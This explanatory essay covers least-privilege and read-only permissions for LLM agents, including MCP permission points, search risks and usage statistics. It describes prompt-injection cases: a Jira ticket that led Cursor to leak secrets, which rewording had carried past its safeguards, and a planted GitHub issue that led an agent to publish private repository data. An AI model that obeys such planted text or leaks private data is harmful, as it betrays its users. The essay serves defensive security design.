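# Read-only access for LLM agents whose everyday work includes writing and searching

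## LLM agents, permissions and the principle of least privilege

Read-only access is permission to view or retrieve data but not to change it. Administrators routinely give it to auditors and reporting programs so that they cannot damage records by mistake. It is an obvious first choice for LLM agents too. An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained on text that produces text in reply) that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal using tools, which are functions it can call, such as "search tickets" or "edit file". However, much of the work people give agents involves changing something, such as writing a note or editing a file, and the share of tools that make changes is growing.

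*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the messages it finds and writes the file. The user doesn't list these steps, so the agent chooses each one based on the result of the last.

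### How a tool call reaches a real system

The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions, and a good deal of this software now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard by which servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes the two sides: a server exposes data, and a client, which is the AI application, connects to it. The July 2026 release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. (Automated builds fetch the same kit over and over, so the figure measures activity and says little about the number of users.)

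Suppose a user asks a support agent to note on a refund ticket that the money has gone out. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the messages involved. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a schema of the arguments it accepts and, normally, a plain-language description. The client gives the model this list along with the user's request. The model picks a tool, say "add note", and supplies the ticket number and the wording. The client sends this call to the server, which runs its own code against the ticket system and returns the result. The client then passes the result to the model.

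Permissions can be applied at four points on this path: the list of tools, the tool server, the credential and the resource. Controls at these points differ a lot in strength.

A model will rarely try to call "delete ticket" if that tool isn't in its list. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server may return only the tools that the caller is authorized to use. This is easy to do and prevents many simple mistakes. But if the server would still run "delete ticket" for any caller that sent the right name, the shorter list has hidden the tool without blocking it. Clients must also treat a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a note that a tool only reads is only as reliable as whoever wrote it.

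The tool server can do more, because it receives the whole call, including the ticket the agent named. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls. It also recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny any call. In the 2026 version, the tool's name also appears in a header outside the message body, so a gateway (a checkpoint on the network between client and server) can allow or block calls by name. But a tool's name doesn't always show whether a call reads or writes. One of the specification's own sample tools, "execute_sql", takes a database query as its argument, and its name is the same whether the query looks up a row or deletes one.

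A credential, such as a password, key or access token, is what a program presents to show that it may act. Its scope is the set of operations and resources it covers. The authorization chapter of the Model Context Protocol requires a server to check that a token was meant for that server. If the token's scope is too narrow for a call, the server should refuse the call and name the scopes it needs. Implementing the chapter is optional, however, and servers that communicate with the client through a local program's standard input and output take their credentials from the environment instead. Those credentials may well be the user's own key, which allows everything the user can do.

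The resource itself, here the ticket system, makes the last check, using its own record of who may do what. Every request for a ticket must pass this check, so it is the hardest to bypass, but it also has the least information about the agent. If the tool server logs in as an administrator on behalf of every agent, the ticket system will grant every agent's requests administrator permissions.

### Least privilege, and three kinds of operation

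Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out design principles for secure systems. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Another, least privilege, governs how much access to give: every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, quotes their reasoning. Least privilege primarily limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can affect one another, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely.

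Accidents come before attacks in that reasoning. This suits agents, since a model can misread a request and edit the wrong file without any attacker involved.

The usual example of least privilege is an account that exists only to make backups. It needs to run the backup software but not to install anything else, so the administrator withholds the right to install. People tend to forget that the principle also requires enough privileges to complete the job. Read-only access may be right for an agent that only reports on tickets, but an agent whose job is to add notes to tickets cannot do its job with it. Giving that agent read-only access fails the principle as much as giving it too much access would.

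Anyone granting the least access must first say what kinds of access exist. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. For agents, it helps to distinguish a third operation.

- Reading returns the contents of an item that the caller names, such as ticket 745.
- Searching takes a query and returns matching items from a whole collection. The caller need not know beforehand that any of them exist.
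- Writing creates, changes or deletes something that the system stores.

Permission systems often treat searching as a form of reading, which is fair in that neither is meant to change the data. But an agent that can search every ticket in the company has far more access than one that can read a single ticket. Writes also vary widely, from adding a note to quarantining a record, which means setting it aside so that nobody uses it until someone has reviewed it.

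### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Two kinds of failure explain why security engineers worry about an agent's access even when its user is honest and its model is competent.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the agent mistakes for instructions. The user's request and the results of tool calls all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, that used a harmless-looking ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. When Cursor processed the ticket, it leaked secrets from the code repository, or even personal files such as cloud-service credentials from the user's machine. Simple changes in wording were enough to get past the model's built-in safeguards. The attack worked only if the developer had carelessly switched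 off human approval for the Jira tools or let Cursor run without stopping to ask. Processing a ticket did not require access to cloud credentials, and Christodorescu and colleagues class the case as a breach of least privilege, among other principles.

The other failure, the confused deputy, is older than language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its access on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory.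 The operating system found that the compiler had a licence to write there and let it write debugging output over the billing records.

In Hardy's analysis, no check failed. The compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. An agent is in much the same position when it holds a user's credential and reads text from anybody who can file a ticket. Prompt injection is one way to exploit that position, but not the only one. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also treats the confused deputy as a problem for MCP proxy servers.

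Would least privilege have saved the billing file? Yes: the compiler needed to write one file and had a licence for a directory. But Hardy points out that the statistics file needs protecting too. With a licence for that file alone, the compiler would still have overwritten the statistics for any user who typed in the right name. So a narrower grant reduces what a deceived program can ruin, and whatever the program legitimately writes to stays exposed. (Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write there. The compiler would hold one for the statistics and use one supplied by the user for debugging output, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.)

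For an agent, the equivalent of the statistics file is all the material it works on every day.

### Why the principle is harder to apply to an agent

The principle of least privilege is workable for an ordinary phone app. Christodorescu and colleagues use Android as their comparison. An app generally does a fixed set of things. Its developer selects the permissions it needs and presents them to the user at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them.

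Most of what this procedure depends on is missing when an agent does the work. Nobody has written a program for the task, so there is no code to analyse. The task is stated only in a natural-language request, which is often underspecified, and the next request may be quite different. The paper gives the example of asking a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (GitLab is a site where programmers share code and discuss problems with it.) The least access for this job would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. This policy is clear, but nobody could have written it before the request arrived.

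The user then asks the agent to summarise the same issue, so the agent has to read the discussion but no longer needs to comment. One option is to wipe the agent's context (the text it has accumulated so far) and work out a new policy from the new request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure but wasteful, because the agent loses what it had gathered. If the context stays, it may contain text from strangers, and an attacker's suggestions may influence the new policy. MCP's authorization rules don't solve this problem either. Clients should request only the scopes their intended operations require, which assumes that somebody knows what those operations will be. A client that needs more scopes requests them together with the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions other operations need. This is sensible for an application with stable functions, but an agent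 that moves from task to task can keep the right to comment after the task that required it has ended.

Leaving the policy to a language model also makes access decisions less predictable. A conventional access check gives the same answer every time, but a model's answer can vary, and a skilled attacker can search for inputs that make it decide wrongly. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a checker that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. An attacker can still exploit the remaining 1%.

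Helpful behaviour can also resemble prompt injection. An agent summarising issue 745 might discover that it depends on another issue, and read that one too to give the user a complete answer. Most users would be pleased, yet the agent has adjusted its task because of something it read, which is also how prompt injection works. According to the paper, the two differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. A permission limited to issue 745 doesn't depend on either factor, so it blocks the helpful reading of the second issue as well as the attack.

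All this applies most fully to a general-purpose agent working in someone's browser, and the claim that an agent has no developer is too strong for narrower agents. A company that sets up a support agent can choose its tools and credential before the first request comes in, which places a real limit on what the agent can do. Within that limit, the company can foresee that the agent will write notes on tickets, but not which tickets, what the notes will contain, or whose text the agent will have read just before writing them. It is therefore still unclear what "only the access it needs" means for an agent whose job includes writing.

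## How much of an agent's work requires writing

If few agents had to write, this difficulty would be minor, because administrators could give nearly all of them read-only access and handle the exceptions by hand. Two 2026 studies offer evidence on how common writing is. One counted the tools that people install for agents, and the other sampled the calls that agents make. Their figures seem at first to disagree.

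### The tools people install

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used*, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers that developers created between November 2024, when MCP came out, and February 2026. Stein started with 73,338 candidates from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, projects with no stars, and pages that weren't servers with clearly defined tools.

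A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three classes based on their names, descriptions and arguments. Perception tools read data, such as by querying a database or searching the web. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, plan or analyse. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a robot arm's position. Human validators labelled samples of the tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

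If each tool is counted equally, about 51% of these tools are for perception and 36% for action. Weighted by downloads, the share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026 across the 3,854 servers for which Stein had monthly download figures. For servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the rise.

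Downloads are only a rough proxy for use, since someone can install a server without an agent ever calling its tools. The figures also miss remotely hosted servers and copies already on a machine. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than routine production use.

The percentages are also calculated as if each installation were one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers one tool that reads and three that write, an agent that installs it and only ever reads will add three times as much to the action share as to the perception share. Most servers mix the two kinds, so this could matter a good deal. A few popular servers can also move the total, since 13 servers account for 79% of downloads on NPM, one of the two package registries that supplied the data.

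"Action" is also a broader category than writing, since it includes logging in to a site, running code in a sandbox and clicking in a browser. An agent that clicks through five web pages to find a shop's opening hours has used an action tool but changed nothing that matters. Browser and computer tools drove the increase, so 65% is probably too high an estimate of how much agent work involves writing. Still, the trend shows that people are installing more and more tools that could change things, and permissions have to account for what an agent could do.

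### The calls agents make

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers' software uses to access Claude models. Claude classified each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible (Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer), and 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

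A Claude model classified these calls, which were themselves made by Claude models, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The staff checked the classifications against internal data where they could, and found that Claude often marked calls as involving a human when none was involved. They therefore treat 80% as an upper bound on the share of calls with direct human oversight. Claude could also have missed some oversight, because a customer may have a reviewer later in the process whom Claude could not have known about. Some of the riskier calls may have been tests. Anthropic can't tell, for example, whether a financial trade in the sample actually went through.

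The 0.8% figure is also a share of calls rather than jobs. Anthropic sampled by call, so work with many small steps weighs heavily, and software engineering makes up nearly half the sample. A coding agent that edits the same file forty times contributes forty reversible calls. If another agent makes fifty calls to investigate a complaint and the last one emails the customer, only 2% of its calls are irreversible, even though the email was the purpose of the job.

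The two findings are compatible because Stein classified installed tools by what they can do, while Anthropic classified calls by whether anyone could undo them. An edit to a file under version control, which keeps earlier versions, is an action in Stein's scheme and a reversible call in Anthropic's. A developer who installs a file-editing server and has an agent make such edits all day adds to the action share but not to the irreversible one. Reversibility is only one of the properties that determine how serious a write is. The populations also differ, since Stein's downloads may serve agents built on any company's models and Anthropic could see only its own traffic.

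Neither data set includes the share of jobs an agent cannot finish without writing, which is what somebody setting permissions would most like to know. It can't be inferred from a high share of action tools, because an agent may have tools it never needs, or from a low share of irreversible calls, because the other 99.2% of calls include both reads and writes. Both data sets also end in early 2026, and coding agents have been spreading quickly. Anthropic has since reported that the proportion of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. For now, going through the jobs themselves is the better guide.

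### Jobs that reading can finish

Read-only access is enough when the agent's job is to answer the person who asked, because it can reply in the conversation and doesn't have to store the answer anywhere. Such jobs include summarising the issues in a code repository (GitHub's name for tickets that report bugs or request changes), reading a proposed code change and telling the developer what is wrong with it, and analysing logs (a program's records of what it did) to find out when and why something failed.

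Whether a task requires write access can depend on where the result goes. GitHub's documentation for its MCP server (2026) lists separate tools for reading a pull request (a proposed code change) and for writing a review of it. A reviewing agent needs the second tool only if its comments should appear on the pull request's page, where the rest of the team will see them. Similarly, the agent in the earlier example that searched a mailbox and saved a summary to a text file would not have needed to write anything if the user had been content to read the summary in the chat window.

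| Job | What an agent can do with read-only access | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise open issues | The whole job | Nothing |
| Review a code change | The whole job, if the developer reads the findings in the chat | Posting the review for the team |
| Analyse logs | The whole job, if the logs contain the cause | Starting a new run to test an explanation |
| Fix a failing build | Find the likely cause and propose a change as text | Editing the code and testing the edit |
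| Sort new tickets | Read each ticket and recommend a label and an owner | Applying the label and assigning the ticket |
| Answer a customer's ticket | Find the facts and draft a reply | Posting the reply |
| Keep documentation current | Find the outdated passages and suggest wording | Changing the pages |

In the last four rows, the agent produces a draft and a person does the writing. This can work well. Copying and pasting one reply takes the person a few seconds, but if the agent handles two hundred tickets a day, the person is left with much of the tedious work that the agent was supposed to remove.

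In the case of the failing build, denying the agent write access makes its work worse, as well as leaving the last step to somebody else. A build is the automated process that turns source code into a working program and usually tests it. An agent that can't save its proposed change anywhere can't run the build on it, so it offers the developer an untested guess. If it could write to its own branch (a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main code), it could test the fix and try another if the first failed.

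### Writes inside reading jobs

Even the jobs at the top of the table can involve some writing that the user never asked for. If the logs run to several gigabytes, far more than fits in the model's context, a sensible agent will save the relevant lines in a scratch file and work from that. On a long job, the agent may keep progress notes so that it can carry on after its context fills up. It may also have a memory that lasts between sessions, where it might record that an alarming error turned out to be harmless. A strict read-only grant that covers the agent's own workspace would block all of this, and an agent that has lost its notes halfway through a log will probably do the job badly.

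The notes agents save for themselves are easy to leave out of a count of writes. Stein classifies scratchpads as analysis and memory as resource management, both under reasoning. That makes sense in research on how agents affect the outside world, which a private scratchpad doesn't change. But saving a note still requires write permission on the system that stores it. Reasoning tools make up only about 3% of the downloads, but that share is a poor measure of how often agents take notes, because they can also do so with ordinary file-editing tools, which Stein classifies as action.

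Some reading tasks also involve small writes, such as recording what has been read. GitHub's server has one tool for listing a user's notifications and another for marking them as read. An agent with read-only access can summarise this morning's notifications well, but it can't mark them as read, so it will find them still unread tomorrow.

An agent that reads logs may need to write scratch files or store memory, but that is not a good reason to let it edit the logs. It can write scratch files to a separate directory that no one else relies on and that the system empties after the job, while everything else stays read-only. Persistent memory is more complicated, because a later session will read what this one stored and may act on it.

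### Two tasks on GitHub

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) follows one coding assistant from a job that only needs reading to one that needs writing. The assistant connects to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server, using its user's classic personal access token. The token has the "repo" scope, so it works in every repository the user can access. This setup gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write.

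The user first asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. According to Parkinson and colleagues, this takes two read-only tools on that repository. (They don't name the two, but GitHub's tools for listing issues and for reading a single issue would do.)

GitHub's documentation for the June 2026 release of the server supports the count. By default, the server offers 41 tools, 16 of which can write: seven to pull requests, six to repositories and three to issues. They range from adding a comment to deleting a file. The assistant therefore doesn't need 39 of the tools for the summary. The figure of 16 understates how much the assistant could change, because GitHub (2025) has been merging related tools into single ones that take the operation as an argument. One tool now creates, submits and deletes reviews. Another can edit an issue's text, replace its labels, assign it to someone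 or close it.

GitHub also issues fine-grained tokens, and the user could restrict one to reading that single repository. Parkinson and colleagues point out that such a token would have prevented a reported attack in which an injected instruction got an agent to publish its user's private repositories. The token gives the assistant exactly the access it needs for the summary, but the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing to the repository. The request after that may concern a different repository, which the token doesn't cover.

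The server's default tools don't fit the second task very well either. They let the assistant delete files and merge pull requests, which the task doesn't require, but they don't include the tool it needs to fetch the logs of a failed build. That tool belongs to a group that the user has to switch on separately.

The repair also does not require write access from start to finish. In the version that Parkinson and colleagues work through, the assistant spends six minutes reading the code to diagnose the fault. It then obtains write access, makes the fix, and gives up both read and write access after another six minutes. If it had asked at the start to read and write for twenty minutes, it would have held write access more than three times as long. These timings come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, so they are not evidence of how long real repairs take. But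 the order of events is realistic, because a programmer has to find a fault before fixing it, and finding it is mostly reading.

### Starting an agent read-only

Nearly every job begins with reading, and some involve nothing else, which is a good argument for starting agents with read-only access. By the time an agent needs to write, its user can know which file it would change and why, which nobody knew when the request came in.

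Too little access is also easier to notice than too much. If an agent lacks access it needs, a call fails, and the administrator can widen the grant once somebody notices. Excess access doesn't make calls fail, so nobody has a reason to look, and a grant that starts out too wide will tend to stay that way. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study by Koishybayev and colleagues (2022) of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs such as builds), in which 99.8% of the workflows had more privileges than they needed.

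Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already had read-only permissions by default as of August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025). It could, without asking, look through the directory where the user had started it, but it needed approval before changing code or systems. Users could also grant lasting permission for routine tasks. GitHub's server allows writing by default. Its read-only mode, which someone must turn on, removes the writing tools even if a user has requested them by name.

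The usual reply is that people soon widen such defaults. Anthropic's research on autonomy gives this some support. Among users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, a setting in which the agent acts without asking. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. On this view, a read-only default protects beginners for only a few weeks.

This seems to me too quick a conclusion from those numbers, though "soon" does describe a good many users.

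Even among users with 750 sessions, somewhat under 60% of sessions still kept some manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so comparing them with new users is partly a comparison between different people. Anthropic adds that some of the shift away from manual approval may come from users adjusting the settings to preferences they already had. Experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that some had stopped approving each step and instead watched the work and stepped in.

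Claude Code is also an unusually hard test for a read-only default, because people mostly use it to write code. A default that stops the agent at every edit gives users a reason to switch to full auto-approve almost immediately, which removes the restriction on every kind of action, including those they would have wanted to be asked about. Users would have much less reason to switch if the default allowed ordinary edits within the project and stopped only the more consequential writes.

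## What read-only access prevents, and why searching needs its own limits

A read-only default helps only if something blocks the write when the model attempts one, whether the model has misread the request or followed a prompt injection. An agent described as read-only may be connected to a database that rejects every change it sends, or it may only have been instructed not to change anything, which doesn't block a write.

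### Five ways to make an agent read-only

Suppose a company wants a support agent to look up orders without ever changing them. It can impose this in at least five places.

| Where the company imposes it | If the model tries to delete an order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The deletion goes through | A claim |
| Read-only label on the tool | The deletion goes through, perhaps without a confirmation prompt | A claim |
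| Read-only mode of the tool server | The server refuses, or never offered a deleting tool | Enforced for calls through that server |
| Read-only credential | The order system refuses | Enforced for every program using that credential |
| Read-only database role | The database refuses | Enforced for every query under that role |

An instruction still has some use, since a competent model will usually follow it and so waste fewer calls. But it reaches the model as text, alongside text from customers. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, doubts that anyone can rely on such instructions every time, because an attacker can phrase a hostile request in endlessly many ways. (Simon Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection".)

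The Model Context Protocol has a standard read-only label called readOnlyHint. In the schema for the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a value of true means that the tool "does not modify its environment." Like the other annotations, the label is only a hint, and clients shouldn't act on it if the server is untrusted. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the label since the November 2025 version.

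When the original proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked whether a label is worth having if the client can't trust it. In a March post about the labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) answers that it depends on who runs the server. If a company wrote the server itself, its client can reasonably skip the confirmation prompt for tools marked read-only and keep it for the rest. A tool on a stranger's server could carry the same label and still delete files. A false label is then worse than none, because clients are supposed to assume that an unlabeled tool can write destructively. However, many servers come without labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply that assumption.

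A read-only server mode is stronger because the server itself refuses writes. GitHub's read-only mode is an example, and Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users turn it on. However, the mode governs only calls that pass through that server, so if the token behind it permits writing, any other program that holds the token can still write. The mode can also have bugs, so it is best to combine it with a credential that can't write.

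When an agent has a read-only credential or database role (a named set of permissions attached to a login), the system that holds the data rejects any change the agent attempts. This solves the problem that the "execute_sql" tool has the same name whether a query reads or writes data. Nobody has to classify the model's query in advance, because the database checks each operation against the role when it runs the query.

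A read-only role covers only one system. The support agent may be unable to change an order but still have a tool that can email the order history to anyone.

### What a read-only agent can still do

If the company enforces read-only access to the orders, the agent can't delete one, either by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of it. But read-only access doesn't stop the agent from disclosing what it reads.

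Permission levels usually rank access by how much it lets somebody change. Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical scale on which reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. Reading private data, such as payroll records, therefore scores the same as reading anything else. They point out that the scale deliberately ignores confidentiality, and they track sensitive data separately.

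An agent can disclose private data just by answering a question. If a manager asks it about salaries in a shared chat channel, everyone in the channel sees the reply. It can also send data outside the company without any tool for writing or sending messages. A web address can contain text, and requesting the page delivers that text to the site's owner. Willison notes that data can get out the same way when an image loads or when the user clicks a link the agent provides.

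The agent can also believe false information that it reads. Suppose an agent is analysing logs, and one entry, planted or mistaken, attributes a fault to the payment service when the cause is elsewhere. The agent passes this on, and an engineer restarts the payment service in the middle of the working day. Read-only access for the agent doesn't prevent this, because the engineer uses her own permissions. People act on bad information from colleagues too, but an agent's summary can omit where a statement came from, so the engineer may not realise that she is relying on a single log entry.

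Some reads also change something:

- Many mail systems mark a message as read when a program opens it. If an agent summarises a shared inbox overnight, the staff may assume in the morning that someone has dealt with those messages.
- Fetching a web address can start a job, confirm a subscription or cancel a booking, if the site's owner built the link that way. Web standards ask that an ordinary page request should change nothing of importance, but each site decides whether to comply.
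- Some cloud databases charge by the amount of data a query scans, and many search services charge per query. An agent that keeps rewording a failed search can run up a bill while it changes no data at all.

The definition of readOnlyHint leaves unclear whether an unread mark or a bill is part of the tool's "environment", so two careful developers could label the same tool differently. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit how often callers can invoke tools. This slows a loop of expensive calls, but a spending limit would control the expense more directly.

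*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes as calls that need authorization. That check is fairly simple for a read of one named item but harder for a search.

### What happens when an agent searches

A customer reports that the shop's app has shown an error since she changed her surname. The support agent decides to search for the error.

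The model starts by composing a query, and it can draw on everything in its context. It may well paste in the customer's whole message, including her old name, new name and order number. In a web search, those details go to the company that runs the search engine. This can happen without an attacker, although an attacker could also cause it deliberately through a prompt injection. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent both accidental and malicious leaks. This helps if users read the inputs, but few people will read forty queries carefully.

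In the 2026 version of the protocol, a server can designate arguments to appear in headers outside the message body, so that network equipment can route the call. Because the equipment can then read those arguments, the specification advises developers not to choose sensitive ones. This advice is easy to apply to passwords but harder to apply to search queries, which are usually harmless but occasionally contain a customer's name.

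A search can return items that nobody asked for by name. When the agent searches the company's records for "surname change", the matches may include a personnel file about an employee's divorce. An agent with permission to search a collection can therefore read any part of it that the search returns. The results also show which documents exist, and sometimes a title alone, such as "Redundancies, spring", discloses sensitive information.

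Finally, the results enter the model's context, including any hostile instructions they contain. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an inbox that an agent has permission to read but whose messages contain such instructions. They therefore record who passed authority to whom separately from where each piece of content came from. Permission to read a search result doesn't make its content trustworthy. Searching is riskier than reading a fixed list of documents because an attacker can write a page or ticket to match the agent's likely queries.

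The Model Context Protocol has a label, openWorldHint, for tools that deal with an open-ended set of outside parties. The protocol gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. But a closed system can still contain text written by strangers. A company might reasonably call its ticket system closed because it runs on the company's own network, even though customers write most of the tickets.

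### Limits for different kinds of search

How much each of these steps matters depends on what the agent is searching.

Suppose the company keeps a local index of its product manuals on its own server. Queries don't go to an outside search company, and the results can only include what somebody put in the index. A collection filter is a suitable limit here. The tool server adds a condition to every query, such as "manuals for the mobile app only", and the search ignores everything else. The server has to set this condition itself, because if the model supplies it as an argument, the model can also leave it out.

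The filter doesn't make the remaining text trustworthy. If a program copies customers' forum posts into the manuals collection because they contain useful tips, the filter will let those posts through.

**An organisation's records.** Mail, tickets and shared files are more difficult because different employees can see different things. If the search tool logs in as an administrator, anyone who talks to the agent can find everything. The usual remedy is for the search service to check each match against the user's permissions and drop whatever that user couldn't open. It must do this before the model receives the results, because a model told to ignore a document it has already read may still use it.

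Trimming search results to what the user may open prevents the agent from bypassing the company's existing permissions, but the user's rights are often much wider than the task. A finance director can open the payroll, so her agent could find it while looking for the date of the summer party. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which specific actions are authorized. A collection filter for the task would narrow the agent's search to, say, staff announcements.

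Trimming also assumes that only the person who asks will see the answer. If the agent posts its answer in a shared channel or on a ticket, it should search with the rights of the least privileged reader, but possibly nobody knows who that is.

On the open web, the company doesn't control the pages an agent searches, and every request goes to someone else's computer. A list of allowed sites limits both whose pages the agent can read and where it can send requests. For a support agent, the list might contain the company's help pages and its suppliers' documentation.

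A list of allowed sites leaves gaps. The search provider still receives the query, even if it returns pages from only three sites. Some of the most useful sites also publish text from anyone with an account, including GitHub, which most programmers would put on their list.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests further restricting a travel assistant that knows its user's private details, so that it can visit only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed itself. This blocks most of the route described above, because an agent that can't construct an address has much less opportunity to put private text in one. But it would also stop the assistant from filling in a hotel's search form by editing the web address, a common way to check prices.

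### The lethal trifecta

Each of these limits has exceptions, and what happens when one fails depends on the agent's other capabilities. Willison calls the combination of three capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. If an agent has all three, someone who controls some of the untrusted content can get the agent to fetch the private data and send it out.

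Suppose an assistant reads its user's inbox. It can see private data, and it is exposed to untrusted content because anybody can send an email. If it can only answer in a window that loads no outside images and offers no links, the trifecta is incomplete because the assistant can't send data out, so the rule permits it. A hostile email may still distort the summary, but the attacker has no obvious way to get the other messages out. If the user then adds a tool for forwarding mail, the trifecta is complete, and a stranger could email the assistant and ask it to forward any password-reset messages.

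Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. He considers products that claim to catch 95% of these attacks inadequate. He lists 17 cases in widely used products between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data left by.

A permission system that examines tools individually will miss the trifecta. As Model Context Protocol observes, the risk of a tool for searching email depends on the other tools in the session. Users often combine tools from several servers, and none of those servers can see the whole set. Five proposals for additional labels were open in March 2026, some of which would let a client detect when a session has all three capabilities. The labels would still be hints, with the same weakness as readOnlyHint.

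### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published its rule in October 2025 and credits Willison's trifecta as one inspiration. It applies until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
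- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A research assistant may browse arbitrary sites and fill in forms if it runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with none of the user's logged-in sessions and little private information. An internal coding agent may change production systems if the company filters what it reads by author, so that strangers' text never reaches it. The travel assistant reads the web and knows private details, so it has to ask a person before it books or pays for anything. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, sees the whole inbox and sends replies on its own breaks the rule. It may keep all three properties only if a person approves its messages or there is some other reliable check.

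The two rules are similar but treat writing differently. For example, a support agent might read customers' tickets, look up their accounts and add notes that only staff can see. The trifecta permits this because an internal note doesn't send anything outside the company, but the Rule of Two requires supervision because adding a note changes state.

The stricter version makes sense because a deceived agent can damage records as well as leak them, and Willison's rule covers only theft. But the stricter wording puts an internal note in the same category as closing a customer's account. Most support work involves reading what customers write, looking up their details and recording the outcome, so a company that followed the stricter rule literally would need someone to approve every note. The rule would be much easier to follow if it distinguished between kinds of state change.

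It is also stricter about reading. Meta counts both sending email and the research assistant's requests to arbitrary addresses under the third property. An agent with no writing tools therefore has all three properties if it can read a company's private records and search the open web. A read-only credential wouldn't change this. The company would have to restrict the searching or move it to a separate session with no private data.

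Meta says the rule doesn't replace least privilege. It doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in the agent's answers. A design that follows it can still fail if the user approves a warning without reading it.

### The GitHub disclosure

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a case with all three parts of the trifecta in a single server. The security firm set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected an agent to it through GitHub's MCP server. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for the agent. Acting as the owner, they then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, collected material from the private repositories, including the fictional owner's salary and plans to move abroad, and published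 it in a pull request on the public one.

The server's code worked as intended. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could see the private repositories because it was working on the user's account. The client, Claude Desktop, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the pull request. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead, but gives no figure.

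The firm, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, ran this demonstration on its own repositories. It shows that the attack was possible with Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, but not how often similar attacks happen to real users. Newer models may be harder to fool, but their permissions would be just as broad.

Parkinson and colleagues' remedy is a token that can only read, and only in the public repository. Either restriction alone would have stopped this disclosure.

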